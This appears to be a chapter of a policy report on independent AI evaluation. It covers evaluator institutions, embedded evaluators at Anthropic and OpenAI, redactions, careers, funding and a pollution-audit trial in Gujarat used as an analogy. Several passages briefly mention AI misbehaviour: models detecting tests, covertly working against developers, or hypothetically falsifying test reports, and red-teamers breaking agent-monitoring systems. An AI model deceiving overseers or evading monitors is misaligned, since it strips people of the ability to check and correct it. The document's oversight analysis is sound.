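| Government institute | Unreleased models, usually by agreement with developers, and official intelligence on threats | Limited by state secrecy and developers' confidentiality | Usually well below developers' | Good, but a new government can change the mandate | Ministers, and developers that can refuse access |
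| Non-profit | Unreleased models and company records, if it can negotiate access | Good, apart from redactions | Often between government and developers | Depends on donors | Donors, and developers that can end access |
| University | Mostly released models | Best | Low for students, moderate for professors | Excellent with tenure, poor on short contracts | Companies that supply credits or might hire the researcher |
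| Assurance firm | The client's system and documents | Often poor, because the client gets the report | Varies widely | Lasts as long as clients keep buying | Clients that can hire someone else |

Access and freedom to publish are hard to combine, because developers share secrets only with people who promise to keep most of them. METR (2026), for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. It gives each unreleased model a codename, and only the researchers testing that model can see its answers. Staff may use only public information when commenting on developers, and new employees practise handling sensitive questions in mock interviews. METR would probably get much less access without these rules. But if the biologist worked there and a company's next model alarmed her, she couldn't discuss it at a conference before METR published its findings.

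METR also shows how quickly a non-profit's prospects can change. It began as a project of the non-profit Alignment Research Center and became independent in December 2023. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If each employee costs $500,000 a year, including computing, that would support 50 people for nearly three years, which is more security than most non-profits have.

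A university would give an evaluator more freedom than an institute would to choose her questions and argue in public. It would also judge her largely by publications, which suits someone who develops new methods better than someone who repeats a sound test on every new model. A professor could also work part-time for an institute, as long as one employer's secrecy rules didn't stop her from publishing research she did for the other.

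Assurance firms offer the most jobs, although the usual figures overstate how many are in independent evaluation. The UK government counted about 12,500 AI assurance jobs in 2024 across 524 firms, but only 84 of those firms specialised in AI assurance. The rest included consultancies with much broader businesses and AI developers that also offer assurance. The total could include people who check their own employer's chatbot or sell software for writing compliance reports.

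Large firms can also have serious conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture as one of its evaluators. In December 2025, Accenture had agreed to help sell Anthropic's models to businesses and to train about 30,000 of its own staff to use them. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is far too big to depend on one supplier, but it has a commercial interest in its clients trusting Anthropic's models. This makes it a poor fit as a third-party evaluator, even if the people doing the evaluation are scrupulous.

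### How governments organise their institutes

The UK put its institute inside a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in November 2023. By 2025 it employed more than 100 technical staff, so engineers, biologists and security specialists could work together there. Being inside a ministry makes it easier to brief ministers and get intelligence from other parts of government. But the department also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and in 2025 it signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. An institute official who publishes a harsh report on either company may therefore embarrass colleagues elsewhere in the department.

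The US centre is part of NIST, an agency with more than a century of experience in measurement and little power to compel anyone. NIST's reputation for technical neutrality helps persuade companies to share their models, but it did less to protect the centre's staff when the president changed in 2025.

Several countries rely mainly on organisations that already existed. Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. Canada's institute is part of its industry department but does much of its research through CIFAR, a research charity, and the National Research Council. France set up its institute, INESIA, without creating a new legal body. INESIA coordinates the national cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria, the national metrology laboratory and a government unit that analyses digital platforms. India chose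 a hub-and-spoke model, with a small centre in the government's IndiaAI Mission and research at universities and other partners.

These networks start quickly because they don't need to recruit a whole staff, and the laboratories would survive if the coordinating office closed. But each laboratory, such as the French metrology laboratory, has its own director, budget and priorities. If an urgent test needed two of that laboratory's engineers for a month, INESIA would have to persuade it to release them, while the UK institute could reassign its own staff. Networks are therefore better suited to research and planned testing than to incidents. They also work well for ordinary products, because testing a hospital's AI system, for example, requires medical and measurement experts whom existing laboratories already employ.

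The EU AI Office is a regulator as well as an evaluator. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them were lawyers and policy officials, so its testing team is much smaller. The AI Act requires the 60 experts on the office's scientific panel to be independent of AI providers. They add knowledge but are not full-time testers. The EU also supports testing facilities for AI in manufacturing, health care, farming and cities. Companies can use them to test products such as farm robots in realistic conditions, but they weren't built to test whether a frontier model can help with a biological weapon.

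### What the new names changed

In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A biologist's work there would have continued much as before, but a sociologist who studied discrimination would have had more reason to look for another job.

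The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, told it to be industry's main point of contact in government, and gave more weight to national security and to risks from foreign AI. That September the centre published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The centre still tested models for hacking ability, so many of the technical skills stayed the same, but the choice of models and questions changed. That choice matters as much to an evaluator's independence as the right to publish.

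Leadership has been unstable too. The US institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* cited reports that Chris Fall would take over the renamed centre. A new director can be an improvement but is likely to review which projects deserve staff, so a permanent institute can have less continuity than its legal status suggests.

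### Evaluators inside the developers

Embedded evaluators are employed by an outside organisation but work inside a developer, often at its offices and on its equipment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for this arrangement. A model can cause serious harm while the developer is using it internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested. The Hugging Face attack illustrates the first problem, because nearly all the agents involved were copies of a model that OpenAI had not released.

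In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. A month later, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI announced four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

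| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, with no announced end date | Six people for four months | An embedded team for six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models covertly work against their developer during training, testing and internal use | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
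| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| What the developer can keep out of the report | Certain sensitive information, but it can't veto publication | Confidential information, and what employees say if OpenAI won't confirm it | Non-public information, and all results on models used only internally |

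News coverage, including *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), highlighted Anthropic's lack of a veto. This is a real protection for METR, which can publish that it considers a model dangerous even if Anthropic disagrees. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce describes its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether to grant any extra access they request. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board,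 which will also get the unredacted report.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation. Suppose Transluce discovered that a research model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack had falsified its test reports. Transluce could tell the committee but not the public. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in hiding the abilities of future products, but it could protect that interest while letting evaluators describe the dangerous behaviour, as long as they didn't reveal how the model works or what else it can do.

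Apollo Research also works under an unusual rule about conversations with OpenAI employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for two weeks, Apollo could look for the gap in the system's records. But if the engineer said that managers had ignored warnings, there might be no record to find. If OpenAI then declined to confirm the claim, Apollo could report only that the company had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives the company some control over testimony against it.

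Critics accuse OpenAI of breaking Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which would discourage employees who have something awkward to say. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

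Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept the promise but is glad that credible organisations are doing useful work there, though no law requires it. That seems fair. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run and examine the model at several stages of training. An evaluator with an ordinary customer's account couldn't do any of this.

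Goodfire's work looks more like consulting. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements, though Goodfire also plans to publish. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that a developer might buy has much more at stake than a consulting fee. Outsiders shouldn't treat Goodfire's work as an independent check on the safety of OpenAI's models, even though it may help make those models safer.

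### Redactions and delays

Embedded evaluators go inside a company to see what isn't public, so a right to redact confidential information can cover nearly everything they learn. Most of the protection for readers therefore comes from the limits on that right. Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also treats the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work as essential to the arrangement. If readers learn that OpenAI removed the evidence for one of four conclusions, they can at least trust that conclusion less.

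Delay can be as useful to a company as redaction. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is sensible for security flaws. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research described spending three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and finding new vulnerabilities. If they had published details before OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities, an attacker or a misbehaving model might have used them. A finding that the company exaggerated a model's safety doesn't require time for repairs, and a few weeks' delay could push its publication past the model's release.

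A better agreement would give developers up to 90 days to fix a vulnerability, a common period in software security, and perhaps ten days to point out factual errors and secrets in everything else. The evaluator could publish its general conclusion at once if waiting would endanger the public. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, has a section on publication and disclosure periods, so the principle of time limits is already part of the programme.

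### What access to Anthropic produced

Two reports that METR published in November 2026 show what private access can add. Both are about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's safety policy treats a large enough speed-up as an early warning, because AI that improves AI could make progress too fast for people to control.

Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the private version added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative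 than "less than two".

The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it suggested a comfortable margin to readers when the company itself saw hardly any. METR could correct this misleading statement because it had access to both versions, which showed a discrepancy that testing from outside would not have exposed.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A company would find it harder to ignore a threshold that an outside evaluator had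 just discussed in public, but the timing doesn't prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

The second report estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That worry is plausible when the subject is how to speed up AI research, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead.

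The redactions matter more because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. From the same data, one competent researcher might conclude that AI was doing most of the work, and another that Anthropic had bought more processors. METR could state its own view freely and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but outsiders couldn't test other interpretations against the evidence. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, made the related point that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If several evaluation organisations had access, as the AI Evaluator Forum proposes, they could check METR's judgement for readers without the evidence becoming public.

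In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, because no settled method can show whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Without an agreed test, evaluators' conclusions depend heavily on judgement, which gives the public more reason to want the evidence. Embedded evaluators are more persuasive when they check something definite, such as whether a public report matches a private one, than when they ask people to accept that a model is safe because of an argument they cannot see.

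### Can a guest be a check?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have to step aside.

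The argument about authority is the strongest. A bank can't send away a supervisor it dislikes, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could choose not to invite it again. Staff numbers matter less, since six people can discover a great deal if they choose what to examine. But they couldn't supervise a company of thousands, and nobody should take their silence about some part of it as approval.

METR's criticism of the August report is evidence against the idea that METR is too close to Anthropic to be useful. Embedded evaluation works reasonably well for checking and correcting a company's claims, but it can't replace a regulator if evaluators have no legal right to stay. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns, from the evaluators' side, that the arrangement may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence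 on decisions about development. A law could fix the evaluator's term and require the developer to give public reasons for ending it early. It could also let a public body choose the replacement, so that the company couldn't replace a critical evaluator with a friendly one.

### From first job to lead evaluator

There is no standard route into any of these jobs. Some people arrive with a doctorate in machine learning, others come from software engineering, cybersecurity or biology, and some enter through a fellowship. A newcomer who can program might start by repairing tests, running them on new models and reading transcripts of the failures. A biologist might start by writing tasks and grading answers. Both learn to recognise implausibly good or bad results, such as a score that suddenly falls to zero because the model's connection to its tools has broken.

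After a year or two, an evaluator can take charge of one kind of test. Small organisations give these evaluators a lot of responsibility. In March 2026, for example, METR reported that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and had found several new weaknesses. An evaluator in that position has to choose targets, decide whether an attack has succeeded and explain it to the engineers whose system failed.

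A lead evaluator needs different abilities. She has to negotiate the scope with the developer, combine evidence from specialists who disagree, and refuse to sign a conclusion that is stronger than the evidence supports. In an embedded team she also argues about redactions, often with people she sees every day. Technical talent helps with only part of this, so an experienced hospital inspector or financial auditor might become a good lead sooner than a talented programmer would.

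Secrecy makes it hard for evaluators to build a reputation. Unlike an academic with published papers to show employers, an evaluator may have spent a year on models she can mention only by codename, and the developer may have redacted her best finding. Employers could help by publishing methods under the evaluators' names, separately from sensitive results, and, once a model is released, by confirming what each evaluator did. Otherwise, good evaluators have a reason to leave for a university, where others can see their work, or for a developer, where colleagues already know about it.

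### Pay and turnover

Developers can pay much more than governments. In 2025 the UK institute advertised technical posts at between £65,000 and £145,000, including an allowance for technical talent that could roughly double a civil servant's basic pay. The main US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 that year. METR advertised research posts at more than $250,000, while leading developers often offered researchers $300,000 to $500,000 plus shares. A senior British evaluator on £145,000, or about $190,000, could double her salary by taking a $400,000 job at a developer, without counting the shares.

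People accept the lower salary for reasons such as public service, freedom to criticise, and access to several companies' models instead of one. The lower salary is harder to accept for someone who wants to buy a house in London or San Francisco. Even ordinary turnover hurts a small team, but there is little public evidence on how long evaluators stay, and it is impossible to tell from advertised salaries how many leave because of money.

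Suppose an institute has 20 evaluators and five leave each year. If it takes four months to replace each one and another six months before the newcomer is fully useful, the institute loses 50 of its 240 person-months, or about a fifth of its capacity. If giving everyone a rise of $50,000, at a total cost of $1 million a year, halved the departures, the institute would regain about 25 person-months, at roughly $480,000 per extra year of work. Hiring more people would be cheaper if suitable people were available, as generalists often are. Biologists who can judge dangerous experiments often aren't available, so institutes get better value from raising the pay of their scarcest specialists than from raising everyone's.

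### Moving between evaluators and developers

Many leading evaluators once worked for developers. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding the project that became METR. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and later became chief scientist of the UK institute. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US institute. People also move from evaluators to developers, and both recruit from the same fellowships.

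Evaluators benefit a great deal from hiring people who have worked at AI developers. Somebody who has trained a frontier model knows which records a developer keeps, how staff might choose the most flattering result and which engineer to ask about it. A team without such a person could spend half of a six-week visit learning these things. Former colleagues may also be franker with someone they trust.

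The same experience can make an evaluator too sympathetic. She may accept a shortcut because everybody used it at her old company, or hesitate to accuse a friend of carelessness. Someone who left a developer after a quarrel may instead interpret every doubtful result against it. Disclosing a past job helps readers allow for these biases, but they still won't know how much to allow.

Cooling-off periods deal with the clearest conflicts of interest, and OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessors includes them along with conflict disclosures. A cooling-off period before an evaluation does relatively little harm if it applies to one company. Someone who left OpenAI in March could spend the next year assessing Anthropic, Google or Meta, as long as she had sold her OpenAI shares. Her team would have to watch for bias for or against her old employer's rivals. But a ban on assessing any developer would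 waste her knowledge when it was most up to date.

A waiting period after the evaluation is a greater burden, since it stops the evaluator from taking a job she may want. If an institute forbids its staff to join any developer for a year after they leave, some of the best candidates won't apply. A fairer rule would cover only companies the evaluator had assessed in the previous year, and the institute would pay her part of her salary while she waits. For an evaluator on $200,000, six months at half pay would cost $50,000. That is a modest price for preventing a job offer in the middle of an important audit, though an institute whose staff left often would have to make several such payments a year.

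Secondments can bring in experts without requiring them to leave their existing jobs for good. The UK institute has drawn research directors from Oxford University, including Yarin Gal and Christopher Summerfield, who kept their academic careers. Someone with a professorship to return to depends less on a developer's goodwill. A secondee who came from a developer, stayed on its payroll and expected promotion there would depend on it more. Such a person could teach a course on how training works or help an institute build its software, but shouldn't help decide whether her employer's model is safe.

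None of these rules can deal with friendships between evaluators and the people whose work they assess. AI safety is a small field, and its members often share offices, homes, social circles and former employers. An institute could ban evaluators from assessing close friends' work, but in a team of six this might leave nobody to do it. Including people from outside the field would work better. A hospital auditor who has never met anyone at Anthropic may need a month to learn how models are trained, but she can ask why the public report gave a different impression from the private one without worrying about upsetting a friend.

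## Who pays for independent evaluation now

An evaluator with no personal ties to a developer may still depend on it for her salary. Whoever pays for an evaluation may be able to choose the evaluator, withdraw the money or withhold the results. A developer that chooses the evaluator can pick someone lenient. If it can also stop paying, the evaluator has a reason to soften her criticism even if nobody threatens her. And if it controls publication, it can accept harsh criticism in private without making it public.

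| Source of money | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can withdraw the money | Who can hold back the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer as client | The developer | The developer, by not hiring the evaluator again | The developer, if the contract allows it |
| Free credits from a developer | The developer, by deciding who gets them | The developer, often at any time | Depends on the access agreement |
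| Philanthropy | The donor, who usually lets the evaluator pick its subjects | The donor, usually when a grant ends | Rarely the donor, but a developer that gave access may redact |
| Government project grant | Officials and expert reviewers | The government, usually when the project ends | Depends on the grant |
| Pooled industry fund | Whoever administers the fund | The contributing companies | Depends on the grant and the access agreement |

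### Developers as clients

Developers can easily afford evaluations, and it seems fair that a company that profits from a model should pay to have it checked. FAR.AI, a research non-profit that tests models, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it asks for-profit developers to pay market rates where practical, partly to avoid subsidising them. It limits its combined income from these developers to 10 per cent of its annual revenue, so it could lose them all as clients and still keep at least nine-tenths of its income.

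The cap also limits how much auditing FAR.AI can sell. An organisation with this rule would need at least $45 million a year from other sources to accept $5 million of paid audits. With $10 million in total revenue, it could sell only one to three audits a year at Brundage and colleagues' lowest assurance level, where each audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. Under such a cap, client fees can supplement other funding but can't pay for a large workforce.

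FAR.AI keeps the right to publish insights that don't reveal confidential information, and it has turned down contracts that restricted its rights. But it signs non-disclosure agreements and often can't comment on its tests of unreleased models. It won't sign anything that would jeopardise its freedom to comment on models the public can use. So if FAR.AI warned a client that its next model was good at hacking, and the client then released the model, FAR.AI could test and criticise the public version but might never be able to reveal the warning.

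AVERI is a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier AI developers. It took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind and has a policy of refusing cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

### Free credits

A developer can also support an evaluator without paying it cash. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies but uses what it calls "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Its inquiry at OpenAI alone used about $400,000 of credits. *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* lists free access among METR's "conflicting incentives" and notes that several developers also provided it to METR for research when METR wasn't evaluating their models.

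Suppose an evaluator spends $2 million of donations a year on salaries and uses $2 million of free credits from developers. Developers then supply half of its resources, although its accounts may show no income from them. If a developer has spare computing capacity, the credits cost it less than their list price, but an evaluator that lost them would have to pay the full price. A developer can therefore gain considerable influence through a fairly cheap gift.

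Evaluators could address part of this by publishing the value of the credits they use from each company. METR's funding page doesn't list these values. Developers could promise credits for a fixed period, regardless of what the evaluator publishes. Neither step would help an evaluator who needs an unreleased model, because the developer can refuse access no matter how much money the evaluator has.

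### Philanthropy

Donations provide most of METR's funding. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR's *Why donate?* says it can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. This rule is stricter than the one Barnes described, under which METR was open to such donations if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

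Large donations can give an evaluator several years of freedom, as the $71 million that METR raised in 2026 should. Newer organisations have less security. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, had launched AVERI. According to AllMind's summary, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed to employ 14 people for two years. If it spent evenly, the money would last about 14 months. An organisation in that position has to look for donors while it is still hiring.

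The pay that AI companies offer also affects how much money evaluators need from donors. Barnes wrote that fundraising partly limited METR's recruiting because this pay was "skyrocketing".

Donors can have interests of their own. AVERI's donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up that would benefit from reliable audits. METR has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led an investment round in Anthropic in 2021. This connection is much weaker than a contract with Anthropic, and METR has criticised Anthropic in public. But a ban on money from developers' employees doesn't cover money from developers' investors, so evaluators should disclose money from either group.

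Donations also don't give an evaluator control over confidential evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* assessed whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No company was paying METR, but after METR wrote a private report for each one, the companies could approve which non-public evidence it used, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. This gave them some control over what readers could see.

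### Government grants

Governments mostly fund outside evaluators through projects. In September 2025, the UK government announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to identify and address the risks of highly capable AI, with the first round due to open in spring 2026. The fund covers research, pilots, prototypes and new methods in the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy, according to OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). That entry, updated on 28 July 2026, lists the fund as active but includes no awards.

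Spread evenly, £11 million would give each sector less than £1.4 million. That could pay for useful prototypes, such as a better way to test a hospital's AI agent, but not for running the test on every new version for the next ten years, because the fund supports innovation and repeating a sound test isn't innovative.

Through its Systemic AI Safety Grants, UK AISI funded 20 projects from more than 300 applications, with up to £200,000 each, to protect infrastructure and other systems that society depends on. At the top salary of £145,000 that the institute advertised in 2025, £200,000 would employ one senior evaluator for only about 16 months, with nothing left for computing. Two public research funders led the selection, which helps keep ministers and companies out of decisions on individual awards. A team that wins a grant still has to start applying for the next one within about a year.

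Government funds can also include money from AI developers. In February 2026 the government said, in an announcement copied by Granted AI, that OpenAI was contributing £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a £27 million research fund run by the AI Security Institute. Microsoft also contributed. The fund pays for research into making AI systems behave as intended, not for evaluations of OpenAI. But the institute also tests OpenAI's models, and the fund would lose about a fifth of its money if OpenAI stopped contributing.

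### The AI Safety Fund

When several developers pool their money and someone else distributes it, no single company picks its own evaluator. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI tried this in October 2023 with the AI Safety Fund, worth a little over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* also lists philanthropic contributors, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn.

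The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 it announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, took over. The Forum now manages money for research that is supposed to help outsiders test developers' models. This matters even if nobody planned it. A fund's rules should specify how to find another independent administrator if the existing one closes.

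The fund has made two rounds of grants. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients in December 2025, chosen from more than 100 proposals. They shared over $5 million, an average of roughly $460,000 each. SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Apollo Research is building monitors that detect agents scheming against their users, and Morgan State University is comparing people's performance in cybersecurity with and without AI. These projects could produce tests that many evaluators use. But none of the 11 project titles mentions checking whether a developer follows its own safety policy, which Illinois auditors will have to do.

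FAR.AI also received a grant from the AI Safety Fund. Its 10 per cent cap covers money from developers and from charitable bodies acting on their behalf, but its policy doesn't specify whether grants from the fund count. They probably should, now that the developers' industry body manages the fund, even though there is no client who could take offence at a bad result.

The fund's main weakness is that it is small. Its $10 million, spent over several years, is less than a sixth of what METR raised in six months. The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects, so the fund is unlikely to pay for regular evaluations.

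### Two plans for bigger pools

Tech Policy Press published a more ambitious plan in July 2025. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the largest AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. To qualify, evaluators would have to show experience of red-teaming and good internal security. They would use approved methods, which the fund could change as technology advanced. They could assess the same company only for a set period, and would have a protected way to report interference.

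Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for each company they considered. Six such companies would contribute $60 million to $300 million a year, enough to employ 120 to 600 evaluators at $500,000 each, including computing. That is more evaluators than even a demanding programme of frontier audits and tests seems to need. A shortage of qualified evaluators would limit hiring long before a lack of money did.

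Capital spending is an awkward basis for the contributions, because a developer that rents its processors spends less on capital than one that buys them, even if both train equally powerful models. Basing contributions on the computing used for training would avoid this. A voluntary fund also can't stop a company from leaving after a damaging report. If one of six equal contributors left, the fund would lose a sixth of its income, and its administrator would be aware of that risk when choosing an evaluator for another dissatisfied company.

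In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed either government or pooled funding for independent evaluation, as part of a framework for regulating frontier AI. Within six months of a law passing, each large developer would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in that developer. Evaluators would certify their independence, possibly by disclosing their funding, pay, shares, board seats and employment. They could generally publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how the developer treated them.

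The framework also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. To prevent this, government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as how rigorously they reason in public, and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high. In other cases, the developer would apparently still choose its own evaluator.

Anthropic would itself be evaluated under these rules, and it already does much of what they would require, such as publishing risk reports and letting METR in. A law that made its rivals do the same would burden Anthropic less than them. But random assignment would take away a choice Anthropic currently has, so the proposal isn't merely self-serving. Its weakness is that it leaves the hardest financial questions open, including how much developers would contribute and who would run the pool.

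### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such changes can work comes from factories in India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different way of hiring and paying those auditors at 473 plants over two years.

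The existing system had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. Yet auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulates, while independent measurements found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking the readings properly, so some auditors probably made the readings up.

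The researchers randomly put about half the plants into a new system with these features:

- Each plant had to use an auditor that the researchers had drawn at random, so it couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees. This covered the cost of an average audit and left a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about these back-checks but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
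- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. The improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones, because some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one.

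About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction was clearest for water pollution and came mainly from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, which they believed were genuine, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28 per cent.

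The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its randomly chosen auditor. And if plants could still choose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would still win business. Reported pollution rose sharply when bonuses began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

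Gujarat adopted only part of the package. In 2015, the state began using software to assign auditors at random, and plants started paying a fixed fee. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the regulator still hadn't introduced on-site back-checks, perhaps because of cost or opposition from auditors. Officials in two other states considered similar schemes but kept their existing rules. 3ie's account of what Gujarat left out is especially credible because 3ie helped fund the trial and had an incentive to present it as a success.

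### What AI could copy

AI evaluators could most easily copy the central pool. Its fees would have to vary more than Gujarat's, because assessing a small chatbot update takes far less work than assessing a new model that runs thousands of agents. If the pool paid $300,000 for each, evaluators would lose money on the harder job or do it badly.

Random assignment is harder with few evaluators. Forty-two auditing firms worked on the Gujarat plants in the first year, while perhaps three or four organisations could judge whether an unreleased model would help someone build a biological weapon. If one has a conflict of interest and another is busy, only two may be left. Choosing between them at random would still be worthwhile, since neither could win the job by being lenient, but a developer could try to influence both with free credits and job offers. It would help to draw the lead auditor from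 a larger group, including firms from outside AI, and let the lead bring in the few biologists with the necessary expertise.

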